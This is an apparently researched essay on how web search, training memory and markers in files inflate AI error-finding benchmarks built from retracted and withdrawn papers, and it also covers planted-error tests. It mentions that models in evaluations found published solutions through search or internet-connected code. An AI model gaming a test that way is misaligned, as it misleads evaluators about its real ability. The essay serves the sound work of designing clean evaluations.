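In a subset that Shao and colleagues labelled by hand, runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850, and the others averaged 0.403. The researchers treat the difference of 0.447 as inflation caused by access to the source. This is probably the closest available substitute for the missing measurement on retracted papers, since here too a published document gives the answer. But the figure is less reliable than the one from Han and colleagues' rerun with a website blocked, because it compares runs that copied with runs that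 didn't, and some of the difference could reflect which tasks had sources that were easy to find.

Fact-checking is another case in which a model can search for the exact text in its prompt. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave models claims that the website PolitiFact had already checked and asked them to choose among its six verdicts, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They scored the answers with macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives every verdict equal weight. The search version of GPT-4o scored 0.50 higher than the standard version, and the search version of GPT-4o mini scored 0.35 higher.

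The two search models linked directly to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46% and 44% of their answers. DeVerna and colleagues were studying whether chatbots can check facts for the public, so for them this was a sensible use of search rather than contamination. In a test of whether a model can assess a claim by itself, the same behaviour would invalidate the score.

In the study, Google's Gemini 2.0 models did worse with search than without it and almost never cited a page. Models also made some mistakes when the researchers gave them summaries of PolitiFact articles that included the verdicts, and the best score was 0.90.

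The outcome of a past event can leak into a forecasting test in the same way. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), a model's Brier score improved from 0.24 to 0.108 when the model received pages that revealed the outcome. A perfect Brier score is 0, and always guessing 50% earns 0.25.

### What carries over to retracted papers

Any estimate for retracted papers has to be inferred from these results. The share of papers for which a model finds the correction is probably much higher than the 3.4% that Han and colleagues found on HLE, because HLE's makers had tried to remove questions that were easy to look up. Scale AI, one of the companies behind the test, says on its page *Humanity's Last Exam* that they checked by hand the questions a model answered correctly only with search, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online.

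Error-finding tests have the opposite bias, since evaluators such as Zhang and Abernethy keep only papers whose withdrawal comments specify the error. A paper's title is also easier to search for than part of an exam question, and the exam question may not be online. Limiting search to academic sources would probably not stop a model from looking up the error, because arXiv hosts both the papers and the comments. Valyu's result on PubMedQA also suggests that such a limit would not work.

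Even so, a model given a paper's exact title will not always find the correction. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) gave nine free AI tools the titles and authors of 15 retracted papers, after removing the word "RETRACTED" from the titles. They asked each tool five questions about each paper and its topic, including whether the paper had been retracted and why. The best tool, ChatGPT 5, answered all five correctly for 8 of the 15 papers, and three tools designed for research did so for none.

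These results understate how often the tools found the retraction, because a tool also failed if its overview of the topic mentioned the paper without a warning. The results are also from the summer of 2025, and newer models may well search better. In CAISI's records, GPT-5 found published solutions more often than its predecessor, o3.

The search tool probably matters as much as the model. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Tay tried several academic search tools on a retracted paper, and only Undermind mentioned the retraction. Undermind often succeeded when its own record of a paper had "RETRACTED" in the title and failed when it didn't. The general web agents from OpenAI and Google did well on the retracted paper Tay tested.

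Without search, models seldom identify a paper as retracted. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall gave three models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models wrongly stated that the article had not been retracted, and when they recognised a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason. These are search-off results for the missing comparison, and Labenbacher and colleagues provide something close to search-on results. Subtracting one set from the other would not isolate the effect of search, because the studies used different papers, models and questions. Neither study tested whether a model could find an error in the text.

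Models also have more room to improve at finding errors than Gemini had on MedQA, since o3 missed the reference error in more than half of the papers Zhang and Abernethy tested it on. Newer models probably read better, so the same leaks would add less to their scores.

The hardest value to infer is *q*, the hit rate once a model has found the correction. Withdrawal comments often reveal less than a leaked exam answer does, but Wang and colleagues' results on question context don't show that partial comments are harmless. Those results concern finding a question without its answer, which in an error-finding test corresponds to finding another copy of the paper the model already has. A comment that names the faulty lemma also reveals a large part of the answer.

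How much search inflates a score depends heavily on the leak rate. Suppose a model reads as well as o3 did and has a hit rate of 95% when it finds a correction. If it found corrections as rarely as Han and colleagues' agents found copies of HLE, search would raise its score by 1.6 points. The increase would be 11 points at the rate for MedMCQA and 28 points at Gemini's rate on MedQA. To measure the increase directly, an evaluator could run one model twice on the 245 papers in Zhang and Abernethy's test set, once with search and once without, and log every page it opened.

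## Tests on withdrawn papers with tools switched off

Zhang and Abernethy have already run the half of this experiment without search. In mid-2025 they gave five models the 245 papers and no tools, and the best, OpenAI's o3, found the author's error in about half of them. Later, Teo and colleagues at the Japanese company Sakana AI ran their reviewing system on most of the same papers, and Barkallah and colleagues at Stanford University tested models on their own set of corrected mathematics papers. The scores differ a lot, but the tasks and grading do too.

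### Choosing the papers

Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, screened the 6,018 papers withdrawn for critical errors and kept 2,190. Zhang and Abernethy then checked these by hand and removed 965.

Some removals were routine, such as papers not in English and extra versions of the same paper. Other papers had comments with identical wording, such as "a crucial sign error in equation 1". Zhang and Abernethy suspected that arXiv had once offered this wording as a template. Authors may have submitted it unchanged, and a model graded against it would then fail for not finding an error that didn't exist.

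The test excluded papers whose errors were judged undetectable from the manuscript. These errors included bugs in code, mistakes in a key reference, unreliable raw data and problems that only new observations had revealed. Suppose a proof relies on a theorem from an earlier paper, and the theorem turns out to be false. Every other step may be valid, so a model that sees only the manuscript may have no reason to object. A model with search might find that the earlier paper's author had withdrawn it. If such papers had stayed in the test, a ban on search would have lowered scores for reasons unrelated to careful reading. A few may have remained, since no specialists checked the papers.

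This left 1,225 papers. Zhang and Abernethy picked 245 at random for the test and set the other 980 aside for training future models. The 245 include 128 papers in mathematics, 70 in physics and 37 in computer science, so the results may not apply to fields such as medicine.

They may not apply to retracted journal articles either. According to the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, withdrawn preprints have a very different profile from retracted articles. It quotes Vedran Katavić, who studies retractions at the University of Zagreb, as saying that peer review generally removes factual and methodological errors. An error that a journal's reviewers missed may also be harder for a model to find.

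### Hit rates without tools

The researchers gave each model every paper as a PDF and, where available, as LaTeX, the code used to typeset it. LaTeX preserves formulas exactly but can lose page and section numbers, and the researchers left out the images. For the 29 papers without LaTeX, they reused the model's answers from the PDF.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 served as judges, and a paper counted as a hit only if both found a match. Zhang and Abernethy had planned to use Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a third judge but dropped it because it did so badly on the test itself.

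The table gives the hit rates at 5. The last two columns show what the PDF scores would have been with only one judge.

| Model | PDF, both judges | LaTeX, both judges | PDF, o3 as only judge | PDF, Gemini as only judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 48.2% | 50.6% | 50.2% | 80.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2% | 36.3% | 41.2% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.4% | 34.7% | 40.4% | 66.5% |
| o4-mini | 38.0% | 38.8% | 40.4% | 72.7% |
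| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% | 24.1% | 12.2% | 24.1% |

With 245 papers, chance can easily move a hit rate near 50% by about six points in either direction. For o3, the two formats differ by only six hits (118 against 124), which could easily be due to chance, but its lead of at least nine points over the other models is probably real.

The format mattered much more for Claude, which had 27 hits from PDFs and 59 from LaTeX. It reported a problem in about a third of the PDFs, and in those it matched the author's error about 31% of the time. Zhang and Abernethy suspect that Claude had trouble processing or understanding PDFs. An evaluator who tested only PDFs would have badly underestimated Claude.

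Some of o3's lead may come from making more guesses, since a wrong guess doesn't lower the hit rate. On average, o3 reported 4.8 problems per paper, compared with 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But o4-mini reported almost as many as o3 and did no better than Gemini. The judges also assessed whether each reported problem was genuine, and accepted an average of about 30% per paper for o3 and 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the judges were right, someone using o3 to check papers would have to dismiss more than two false alarms for every real problem.

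These are all models from the first half of 2025, and newer ones do better. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on part of SPOT, the test by Son and colleagues, using 29 errors in equations and proofs from 26 mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini found 55.2% of them in a single attempt, compared with 21.1% for the best model in the original study. Part of the gain comes from more lenient grading, since the new grader accepted any logically equivalent description of an error.

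### Sakana AI's reviewing system

Sakana AI's system writes full reviews of the kind machine-learning conferences use. It consists of three agents, which are language models with separate instructions. One summarises the appendix, one searches the web for related work, and one reads the paper in three passes and writes the review. For the withdrawn papers, the researchers ran only the reviewing agent. They switched off the search agent for the same reason as Zhang and Abernethy, and left out the appendix agent to save money.

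The reviews contained the exact problem in the author's comment for 34 of the 211 papers (16.11%). When Teo and colleagues also counted reviews that mentioned a similar problem, the score rose to 55 papers (26.07%). Three older reviewing systems did worse, with scores for exact matches between 2.4% and 9.0%. They used OpenAI models, while Sakana's system used Claude Sonnet 4, so the choice of model may explain some of the difference.

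The exact score is lower than the 48.2% for o3, but the two tests are too different to compare directly. Teo and colleagues used only the 211 papers of 30 pages or fewer, which should have made their test easier. They also used o3 as the only judge, because Gemini was too lenient. The most comparable figures from the earlier test are therefore those judged by o3 alone, which range from 12.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 50.2% for o3.

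The difference in the task probably matters more. Zhang and Abernethy asked only for serious errors. Sakana prompts the model to act as a "caring mentor" and write about strengths, weaknesses, questions and possible improvements, focusing on only a few points. A model might detect a doubtful lemma but write about missing experiments instead. The same system did much better on contradictions that Teo and colleagues had inserted into machine-learning papers, the kind of paper it was built for.

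The reviewing agent may not have seen some of the errors. The system normally treats at most ten pages as the main text and sends the rest to the appendix agent, which was switched off. If that limit applied here, the reviewing agent saw only part of 121 of the 211 papers. The results by length are inconclusive. The exact score was about the same for papers of 11 to 20 pages (17.7%) as for shorter ones (17.8%), but it fell to 9.5% for papers of 21 to 30 pages.

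### Papers that their authors corrected

The Stanford test, ArxivMathGradingBench, has 100 mathematics papers with 109 known errors. Barkallah and colleagues found them through the comments that authors attach to new versions of their papers on arXiv. A program selected comments that contained a word such as "error" or "flaw" and mentioned a lemma, theorem or proposition. A small model, GPT-5.4 nano, then removed comments about typos and formatting, and the researchers checked the rest by hand. The tested model reads the uncorrected version.

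According to the paper's main text, the 100 papers date from 2023 to 2025, but the appendix describes a search limited to January to July 2025 that ended with 35 papers. The appendix may describe an earlier version of the test, or the 35-paper subset that the researchers used for some experiments.

Errors that authors could correct are often less serious than those that led to withdrawal. One author fixed a calculation in Lemma 4.1 and noted that the main results were unchanged. The selection also allowed minor corrections, such as a wrong constant. A model may therefore have to find errors that don't undermine a paper's conclusions. Zhang and Abernethy didn't ask their models to look for such errors.

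Barkallah and colleagues compared two ways of using GPT-5.4 mini to find errors in a paper. In the first, the model read the paper and listed its errors. In the second, it rewrote the paper as a series of self-contained steps, each with its premises, conclusion and proof, and checked each step separately. It then compared any suspected errors with the original paper, in case the rewriting had introduced them. The researchers ran each method up to eight times per paper and pooled the results. The second method found more of the known errors and raised fewer objections that matched no known error, but even after eight runs both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors.

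Finding 60% of the errors here is not better than o3's hit rate of about 50% on withdrawn papers, because the grading here is looser. A model judge accepts any answer that names the faulty result or a step inside its proof, regardless of the explanation given. If the proof is ten pages long, a model can get credit for objecting to a sound step on any of those pages. A model can also report any number of errors, and pooling eight runs makes a lucky match more likely.

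Barkallah and colleagues do not state whether the models had web search in this test, though they should have. An appendix gives the model, its reasoning setting and the full prompts, which don't mention web search. For a separate test on AI-written proofs, the researchers report that they enabled search and said so in the prompt. Search was therefore probably off for the arXiv papers, although the appendix also lists three differences between the two set-ups and web search is not one of them.

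### What a tool-free run requires

Many chatbots search the web through their provider's servers, so disconnecting the evaluator's computer doesn't prevent this. The provider's API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model, is safer because it usually lets the evaluator specify which tools the model gets. Zhang and Abernethy set the list of tools to empty for every model, because "LLMs might find the retraction comments online". The evaluator also has to avoid models with search built in, such as Perplexity's Sonar models. The evaluator should upload the paper as a file, because a model needs web access to open a link.

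Code execution can also give a model access to the web. Running code helps a model check calculations and test claims on small cases, and Zhang and Abernethy suggest it as a way to improve on their results. But if the code can reach the internet, a few lines can download a paper's arXiv page, and models in CAISI's tests reached published solutions in much the same way. An evaluator who wants to allow code should run it without an internet connection.

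In a system with several agents, the ban on web search has to cover all of them, since one agent can pass what it finds to the others. Sakana's search agent normally sends its report to the reviewing agent, so the review could have included the author's withdrawal comment even if the reviewing agent had no search tool. The ban doesn't have to cover a judge that only compares answers with the withdrawal comment, because the judge already has the comment.

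Google's Paper Assistant Tool divides a paper into segments and has separate agents check each one. A final agent combines their reports and uses Google Search to catch references to papers or theorems that don't exist. The tool found 26 of the 29 SPOT errors (89.7%), while Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 in a single attempt. Jayaram and colleagues do not mention in their description of this test whether search was on. If it was, the final agent could have found a correction and given more weight to the objection that matched it.

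Much of the improvement could still be genuine, since the tool uses far more computation on each paper. For one paper, it constructed a counterexample to a false claim that was accepted in the single attempt. That looks more like mathematical work than lookup, but one example can't show how the tool found the other errors.

The prompts also have to match the tools available to the model. One of Sakana's published prompts tells the reviewing agent to "Verify all unknown claims with a web search, before pointing them out". If the researchers kept this instruction when they turned search off, the model may have held back objections that it could not check online. The score would then be too low because of the prompt, not the model's reading.

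Finally, evaluators should report these settings. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, finds that papers from 2025 and 2026 were much more likely than earlier ones to state whether a model's reasoning mode was on, which suggests that reporting habits can improve. For an error-finding test, the report should name the exact model version and list the tools available to each agent, including any code environment and whether it had internet access. A count of the tool calls in the logs would also help, because it would show whether the settings worked.

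### How vague comments limit a clean test

Even with every tool off, the score depends on how well the authors described their errors. If a withdrawal comment identifies only the faulty lemma, a strict judge will probably reject even an answer that finds the author's error, and a lenient one will probably accept any objection to that lemma.

The choice of judge can therefore change the score more than the choice of model. The same o3 answers had a hit rate of 80.4% when Gemini was the only judge and 50.2% when o3 was. This 30-point gap is about three times o3's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Vague comments explain part of the gap, but Gemini also tended to ignore the instruction to answer "No" when in doubt.

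In Sakana's test, a small change to the judge's instructions had a similar effect. When Teo and colleagues replaced "exactly the same problem" with "a similar problem", the number of hits rose from 34 to 55. Some of the 21 extra papers are probably cases like the withdrawal over Lemma 9, where the review had identified the right lemma. In others, the review may have raised an unrelated objection to the same part of the paper. Only specialists who read the papers could tell how many of each there are.

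Comparisons between models are more trustworthy than the hit rates themselves, because every model is tested against the same comments. Both judges ranked o3 first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet last in the PDF test, but o4-mini came second with Gemini as the judge and tied for third with o3 as the judge. Large differences between models are therefore more trustworthy than small ones.

Vague comments can also lower the highest possible score. Zhang and Abernethy did not measure how many comments are too vague, but suppose, for illustration, that for 20% of the papers a strict judge would reject any answer because the comment is so vague. A perfect reader would then score 80%, and o3's 48.2% would be about 60% of the maximum. This matters more as models improve, because a model that scored 75% would seem to have missed a quarter of the errors when it had found almost all those it could get credit for.

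Son and colleagues describe related problems in SPOT. An author's note may list only some of the results an error affects, so a model that points to another affected result gets no credit. Conversely, a model may name the right theorem but give an irrelevant reason.

Son and colleagues recommend that experts review the errors models report, especially in highly specialised fields. Jayaram and colleagues went some way towards this by having one of them check every grade the automatic grader gave. This was manageable with 29 errors, but o3 alone reported almost 1,200 problems in the 245 withdrawn papers.

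## What a model can still know without search

With every tool off, a model can't retrieve a withdrawal comment, but its training data may have included it. The file it receives may also show that the paper was retracted. An evaluator can remove that information from the file but can't control what a commercial model has already learned. Choosing papers newer than the model's training data helps only until developers train new models on more recent data.

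### Marks in the document

Publishers often print "RETRACTED" across each page of a retracted article's PDF and before its title. Preprint servers use labels too. *36 Preprints Withdrawn* (Bik, 2026) describes an author whose 36 preprints on the server SSRN were all labeled "WITHDRAWN" by late November 2026. An evaluator who downloads the current copy of such a paper may pass the label on to the model.

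Models usually notice when an article's title labels it as retracted. The three retracted articles that turned up by accident in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* still had "RETRACTED:" in their titles. Thelwall gave the full texts to three models without internet access and asked whether each article had been retracted, and eight of the nine answers were right. The same models recognised at most 18% of a set of much better-known retracted articles from their titles and abstracts.

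Labeling passages in the prompt had a similar effect in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*. Five models were given the original and corrected wording of 59 passages, mostly from EU law, and had to choose the version that applied. They chose the corrected wording 53% of the time, little better than chance. When each passage came with its date and a note identifying the correction, they chose correctly 93% of the time.

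A watermark or title prefix reveals only that the paper was retracted, but the current abstract on Oliynyk's arXiv page names Lemma 7.4. An evaluator who took the PDF of the first version but copied that abstract would give the model the answer.

Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* They had removed retraction statements from the titles of their 219 articles, but two of the abstracts were retraction notices. They noticed only when analysing ChatGPT's answers, and dropped both articles.

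Other marks are harder to see, such as a file name like "retracted_017.pdf" or a PDF's hidden title field. LaTeX files can also contain authors' private comments that don't appear in the finished paper. Whether a model receives any of this depends on how its provider processes files. According to Zhang and Abernethy, Gemini models receive a PDF only as images, while OpenAI and Anthropic give their models both the extracted text and an image of each page. Deleting the word "RETRACTED" from the text therefore does not hide the retraction if the watermark is still in the image.

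The simplest remedy is to use a copy of the paper from before its retraction, such as an early arXiv version. Son and colleagues retrieved archived PDFs for SPOT and checked that each error was still visible. They then converted the papers into text and separate images, which removes the files' metadata but not words printed on the page.

An evaluator should also give the files neutral names, search the text for words such as "retracted", "withdrawn" and "erratum", and check the page images for watermarks. Someone has to read the matches before deleting anything, because "retraction" is also a term in topology. If the test mixes retracted and sound papers, both groups need the same treatment. Otherwise a model might tell them apart by layout, for example if all the retracted papers are preprints and all the sound ones are journal articles.

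### What models recall about retracted articles

Thelwall's main experiment used 161 retracted articles that the models had a good chance of recalling from training. The articles were among those that received the most attention in news and social media, and their journals had retracted them before October 2023, at least nine months before the end of each model's training data. He asked each model whether each article had been retracted, why, and what was in the retraction notice.

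GPT OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, identified 29 of the 161 articles as retracted (18%). Google's Gemma 3 27B identified 25 (16%), and DeepSeek R1 identified 19 (12%).

Even the correct answers often came with wrong reasons. Gemma's answer attributed the retraction of a superconductivity paper to fabricated data and doubts about reproducibility. The retraction notice concerned the origin of the materials, how the researchers made and processed their measurements, and the reliability of the electrical resistance data. A strict judge would not accept Gemma's reason as a match, but a lenient one might.

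For comparison, Thelwall asked the same question about 34,070 articles that had not been retracted, from eight journals published by MDPI. Given the full texts, the models made 55 false claims of retraction, about 0.1% of the usable answers. Almost half of the answers were missing or in the wrong format. Some of the false claims came with invented notices, one of which included a journal name, a volume number and a list of papers that the article had supposedly copied.

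Since false claims were so rare, the models can't have identified 12% to 18% of the retracted articles by guessing. All three also identified the same 14 articles, whereas Thelwall calculated that they would have had about 0.5 in common if their answers were independent. He concludes that the models had learned something about these retractions in training.

The 2025 study by Thelwall and colleagues found no sign of such knowledge in an older model. In September 2024, they gave GPT-4o mini the titles and abstracts of 217 prominent articles and asked it to rate each one's quality 30 times. None of the 6,510 resulting reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the articles received relatively high scores.

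This is weaker evidence about memory than it may seem. The researchers asked about quality without mentioning retraction, and the model's training data ended in October 2023, before some of the retractions. About 30% of the articles had been corrected or replaced, or had only drawn expressions of concern, rather than simply being retracted or withdrawn.

### Why a failure to recall proves little

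If models don't know that a famous article was retracted, they are unlikely to know which lemma fails in an obscure preprint. The comparison is reasonable as a rough guide, since most withdrawn arXiv papers get far less attention than Thelwall's 161 articles. It suggests that training contamination may have little effect on an error-finding test.

But Thelwall's models often explained that the text they had been given did not mention a retraction. They had apparently treated the question as one about the text and may not have drawn on their training, so their answers are weak evidence of what they could have recalled.

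A model's answer about whether an article has been retracted is evidently a poor guide to how it will answer when asked about errors. When Thelwall asked the same models whether the MDPI articles contained clear errors in their methods, Gemma answered yes for at least 97% of the articles in every journal, though it had labelled only 15 of these articles as retracted.

A model that fails one question about a claim can also still answer another question about it. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tried to make models forget claims from scientific papers. They wrote questions about each claim in several formats, such as true/false and fill-in-the-blank, and split them into two sets. In one experiment, which used 141 claims from retracted papers, they trained an open model called OLMo to forget the first set. Its exact answers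 fell from 88% to 45% on that set, but only from 85% to 78% on the second.

The separation was not always so clear. Training OLMo on the second set also considerably lowered its score on the first, and one method made another model, Llama, fail most of the questions in both sets. The researchers had suppressed the answers deliberately, which nobody had done to Thelwall's models. Even so, the OLMo result shows why an evaluator can't use a single question to rule out contamination.

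In an error-finding test, the model reads the faulty passage, which may prompt recall better than the paper's title does. A model that can't say why Xu withdrew the proof of the Jacobian conjecture might still flag Proposition 3.2 when it reads it. It could do so without remembering the withdrawal comment word for word, and its answer would not show whether it had relied on memory.

Training could also lower a score. A model trained on a flawed paper, and on later papers that rely on it, may be more inclined to accept the result and so check the proof less critically. In a follow-up, Thelwall and colleagues took 61 claims from retracted articles and asked GPT-4o mini ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the answers were positive, though the study does not show that the model learned the claims from those articles.

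### Are single papers memorised?

Zhang and Abernethy acknowledge that their models might have seen the test papers in training. The papers date from 2007 to 2024, and 60% are from before 2019. But they argue that a model is unlikely to memorise any single document, because developers train on enormous collections of text and go through them only a few times. Later stages of training, which teach a model to follow instructions and reason, may further obscure any memory of it.

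Research into membership inference tries to work out from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. These methods often fail on large language models, as we would expect if single documents leave little trace, but the methods may also not be sensitive enough. A model could also know that a lemma is false without reproducing any of the text that said so.

The argument is also about single documents, but a withdrawal comment usually appears in more than one. It is on the paper's arXiv page and in the collection by Rao and colleagues, and Zhang and Abernethy's dataset on GitHub has been another public source since 2025. A claimed proof of a famous conjecture may also attract discussion that mentions the error. The argument is therefore more convincing for the models Zhang and Abernethy tested in mid-2025 than for models trained since. They recommend testing on papers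 published after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing.

An evaluator can check for contamination by comparing scores on papers from before and after the cutoff. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) did this when testing whether a model can pick out the main results of a mathematics paper. The test included 3,150 papers posted after the models were released. If the models had relied on memory, they should have done worse on these papers than on the older ones. They did better, at least partly because the newer papers were complete and so easier to measure accurately.

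A withdrawn paper posted this year can be in the test only if someone has already found its error, while an older one may have stood for years before anyone did. If errors found quickly are easier to find, this will raise scores on the recent papers and could hide a drop caused by the loss of contamination.

Another check is to give the model only the title and abstract and ask where the error is. The model can't infer from these that the error is in Lemma 7.4, so frequent correct answers would be strong evidence of contamination. A lack of correct answers would be weaker evidence against it because, as in Thelwall's experiment, the model might need to see the passage to recall the error.

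### SPOT's date limit

Son and colleagues relied on dates when they built SPOT in 2025. They first kept only comments that pointed to a specific place in a paper, which left 1,855 withdrawn arXiv papers and 25,378 PubPeer cases. They then removed errors that could be detected only with outside material and kept only papers from 2024 on, which left 58 arXiv papers and 215 PubPeer cases. Finally, they required confirmation from each paper's authors and checked each case by hand, which left 83 papers with 91 errors.

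The errors are more varied than those in Zhang and Abernethy's test. Thirty-seven are in equations or proofs, 27 are duplicated figures and 18 are inconsistencies in data. The other nine concern statistics, materials or the design of experiments. The average paper has almost 13,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and about 18 images.

The researchers ran ten models eight times on each paper. OpenAI's o3 found the most known errors, 21.1% on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 10.1%, and no other model found more than 6%. Only 6.1% of the errors that o3 reported matched a known one. In up to four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures.

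Training contamination can't have raised these scores by much, because the scores are low. Even if o3 had remembered every error it found, the effect would be 21 points. One of the case studies also suggests that the models had not learned the answers. A mathematics paper had been withdrawn because of a gap in the proofs of Theorems 1.8 and 1.13. Both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro criticised only Section 3, the one part that the gap did not affect. A model that remembered the reason for the withdrawal would probably have criticised a different part.

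However, the date limit excludes errors that take years to discover, which may be the hardest ones, from this part of the test. The arXiv papers come from a collection that ends in September 2024, so their authors must have withdrawn them within about nine months.

### How a date limit expires

A date limit keeps a test valid only for models whose training data ends before the corrections appeared. Suppose an author posts a paper in March and withdraws it in September. A model with a January cutoff has seen neither the paper nor the withdrawal comment. One with a June cutoff may have seen the flawed paper. One with a December cutoff may have seen both, so the paper is not a clean test of that model.

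When SPOT was released, its 2024 limit probably no longer gave full protection against overlap with models' training data. Son and colleagues chose the limit to avoid overlap with the training data of GPT-4o, which they used to screen the papers but did not test. They did test Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a knowledge cutoff of November 2024 according to *FLAWS* (2025), a test made by inserting errors into papers. Claude's training data could therefore have included every arXiv withdrawal in the set, but it still found only about 6% of the errors.

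*FLAWS* had a similar problem because it used papers first posted after January 2025 and tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has a stated cutoff of March 2025. A model may also have seen material newer than its stated cutoff. *FLAWS* warns that stated cutoffs typically cover only the first and largest stage of training, and that developers don't promise to leave newer material out of the later stages.

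A paper's date can also be misleading, because an earlier version may have been public elsewhere. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) describes a collection of papers from 2024 and 2025 that excludes any posted on arXiv before 2024. The researchers checked 200 of the remaining papers by hand and found an older public version of one (0.5%). The risk is small, but an evaluator should look for earlier versions on other preprint servers and the authors' websites.

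By December 2026, SPOT had been public for 19 months. Its dataset is on Hugging Face, so newer models may have been trained on the test itself as well as the original corrections. Some of the improvement in later results, including those from Google's reviewing tool, could come from this. Most of it may still come from newer models being much better at mathematics, but the date limit can no longer distinguish the two causes.

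Evaluators can replace the old papers with new ones, but then scores from different years come from different papers. A model that scores 40% on this year's set may be no better than one that scored 30% on last year's. To compare them fairly, an evaluator would have to run the older model on the new set too, which is impossible once its developer has withdrawn it.

### The OpenAI withdrawals of October 2026

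Testing a model on a very recent error avoids the risk that it learned about the error in training. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. The next day it withdrew three of them because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

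A model whose entire training ended before 6 October could not have learned about the error from these manuscripts or their corrections. An evaluator could give it the first manuscript and no tools, and be fairly confident that any correct answer came from reading the manuscript. The model that wrote the manuscripts would be a poor choice for this test, since it had already missed the error.

If the model had been able to search the web, the same test would have been compromised within a day. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* explains that OpenAI had put the manuscripts in a public GitHub repository with a procedure for revisions, and OpenAI announced the withdrawals there. The Chinese financial website 金融界 reported in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) that each withdrawn paper came with an explanation of the gap. By 10 October, when *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser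 and Grietzer, 2026) linked to OpenAI's log of changes, a model could have learned of the withdrawals from at least three other websites.

A case like this yields few test items. The two dependent manuscripts may not be usable, because a reader might need the first one to see what is wrong with them. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, but the changes included clarifying assumptions and fixing an outdated citation as well as repairing proofs. Even if ten were suitable, chance could move a hit rate near 50% by about 30 percentage points in either direction. The test would also lose its protection once developers trained models on data from October 2026.

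## Errors planted in sound papers

Evaluators can take a sound paper, alter a claim or a step in a proof, and ask a model to find the mistake. This gives them new test papers without having to wait for authors to withdraw any. Because the evaluators planted the error themselves, a model that searches for the paper's title won't find a notice or withdrawal comment describing it.

Evaluators usually edit the paper's LaTeX source and recompile it, so the altered copy looks like the original. They then grade answers against the passage they changed, which is a more precise answer key than most authors' comments. The unaltered paper can serve as a control. If a model raises the same objection to both versions, it has not detected the planted error.

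### How FLAWS makes and filters errors

*FLAWS*, published in November 2025, started with 623 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference. The researchers wanted peer-reviewed papers because these were less likely to contain genuine flaws, and a model that reported a genuine flaw instead of the planted one would get no credit.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro planted the errors separately. Each model listed a paper's main claims and then tried to undermine each claim with one conceptual error. The model could change several passages to keep the text coherent, but a reader had to be able to detect the error from the paper alone. The researchers did not give the models a fixed list of error types.

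GPT-5 produced 9,154 errors and Gemini 4,025. A new instance of the same model then judged which errors were too easy, and GPT-5 rejected about four-fifths of its own. Next, the researchers told another instance that the paper contained an error, asked it to find the error, and discarded every error it found. They also dropped edits that did not match the source text and papers that would not compile. These steps left 5% of GPT-5's errors and 32% of Gemini's. The researchers kept one error per paper from each model's set, which gave 713 paper-error pairs.

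Five models then read the PDFs and returned up to ten excerpts each, ranked by importance. An answer counted as correct if an excerpt overlapped enough with a passage affected by the error, or if a model judge accepted it. The models did not have to explain the error. GPT-5 did best, finding 39.1% of the errors with ten attempts, 19.2% with three and 9.0% with one.

GPT-5's score of 39.1% is a poor estimate of how many errors it would find in ordinary papers, because the researchers had removed many easy errors before the test. GPT-5 had planted 265 of the remaining errors itself, and an instance of it had already failed to find them. It found 30.9% of these, compared with 44.0% of the errors Gemini planted. DeepSeek's model also did worse on GPT-5's errors (28.3% against 39.3%), so they were probably harder for other models too.

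Most of the planted errors seem to be real. When people checked 59 from each model, they accepted 57 of GPT-5's and 53 of Gemini's. The others mostly restated an assumption or limitation of the paper.

### Newer results

Newer models have scored much higher on other sets of planted errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. Its best system, which used GPT-5.5 to check a paper passage by passage, found 71.6% of the errors in a subset of 24 papers. The system found 83.3% of the false claims but only 47.3% of the small changes to formulas and numbers.

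In November 2026, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues reported results for 357 errors in 30 recent preprints in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. Their reviewing system, Skepthical, found 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics papers. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions did best on machine-learning papers, finding 81.1% of the errors. The instructions mattered a lot for some models. On the astrophysics papers, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9% of the errors with a one-sentence prompt and 37.3% with the detailed one.

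Zubeldia and colleagues also had every system review the unaltered papers. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections to these papers were clearly false. Objections to the mathematics were false much more often. Of those the leading systems raised, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

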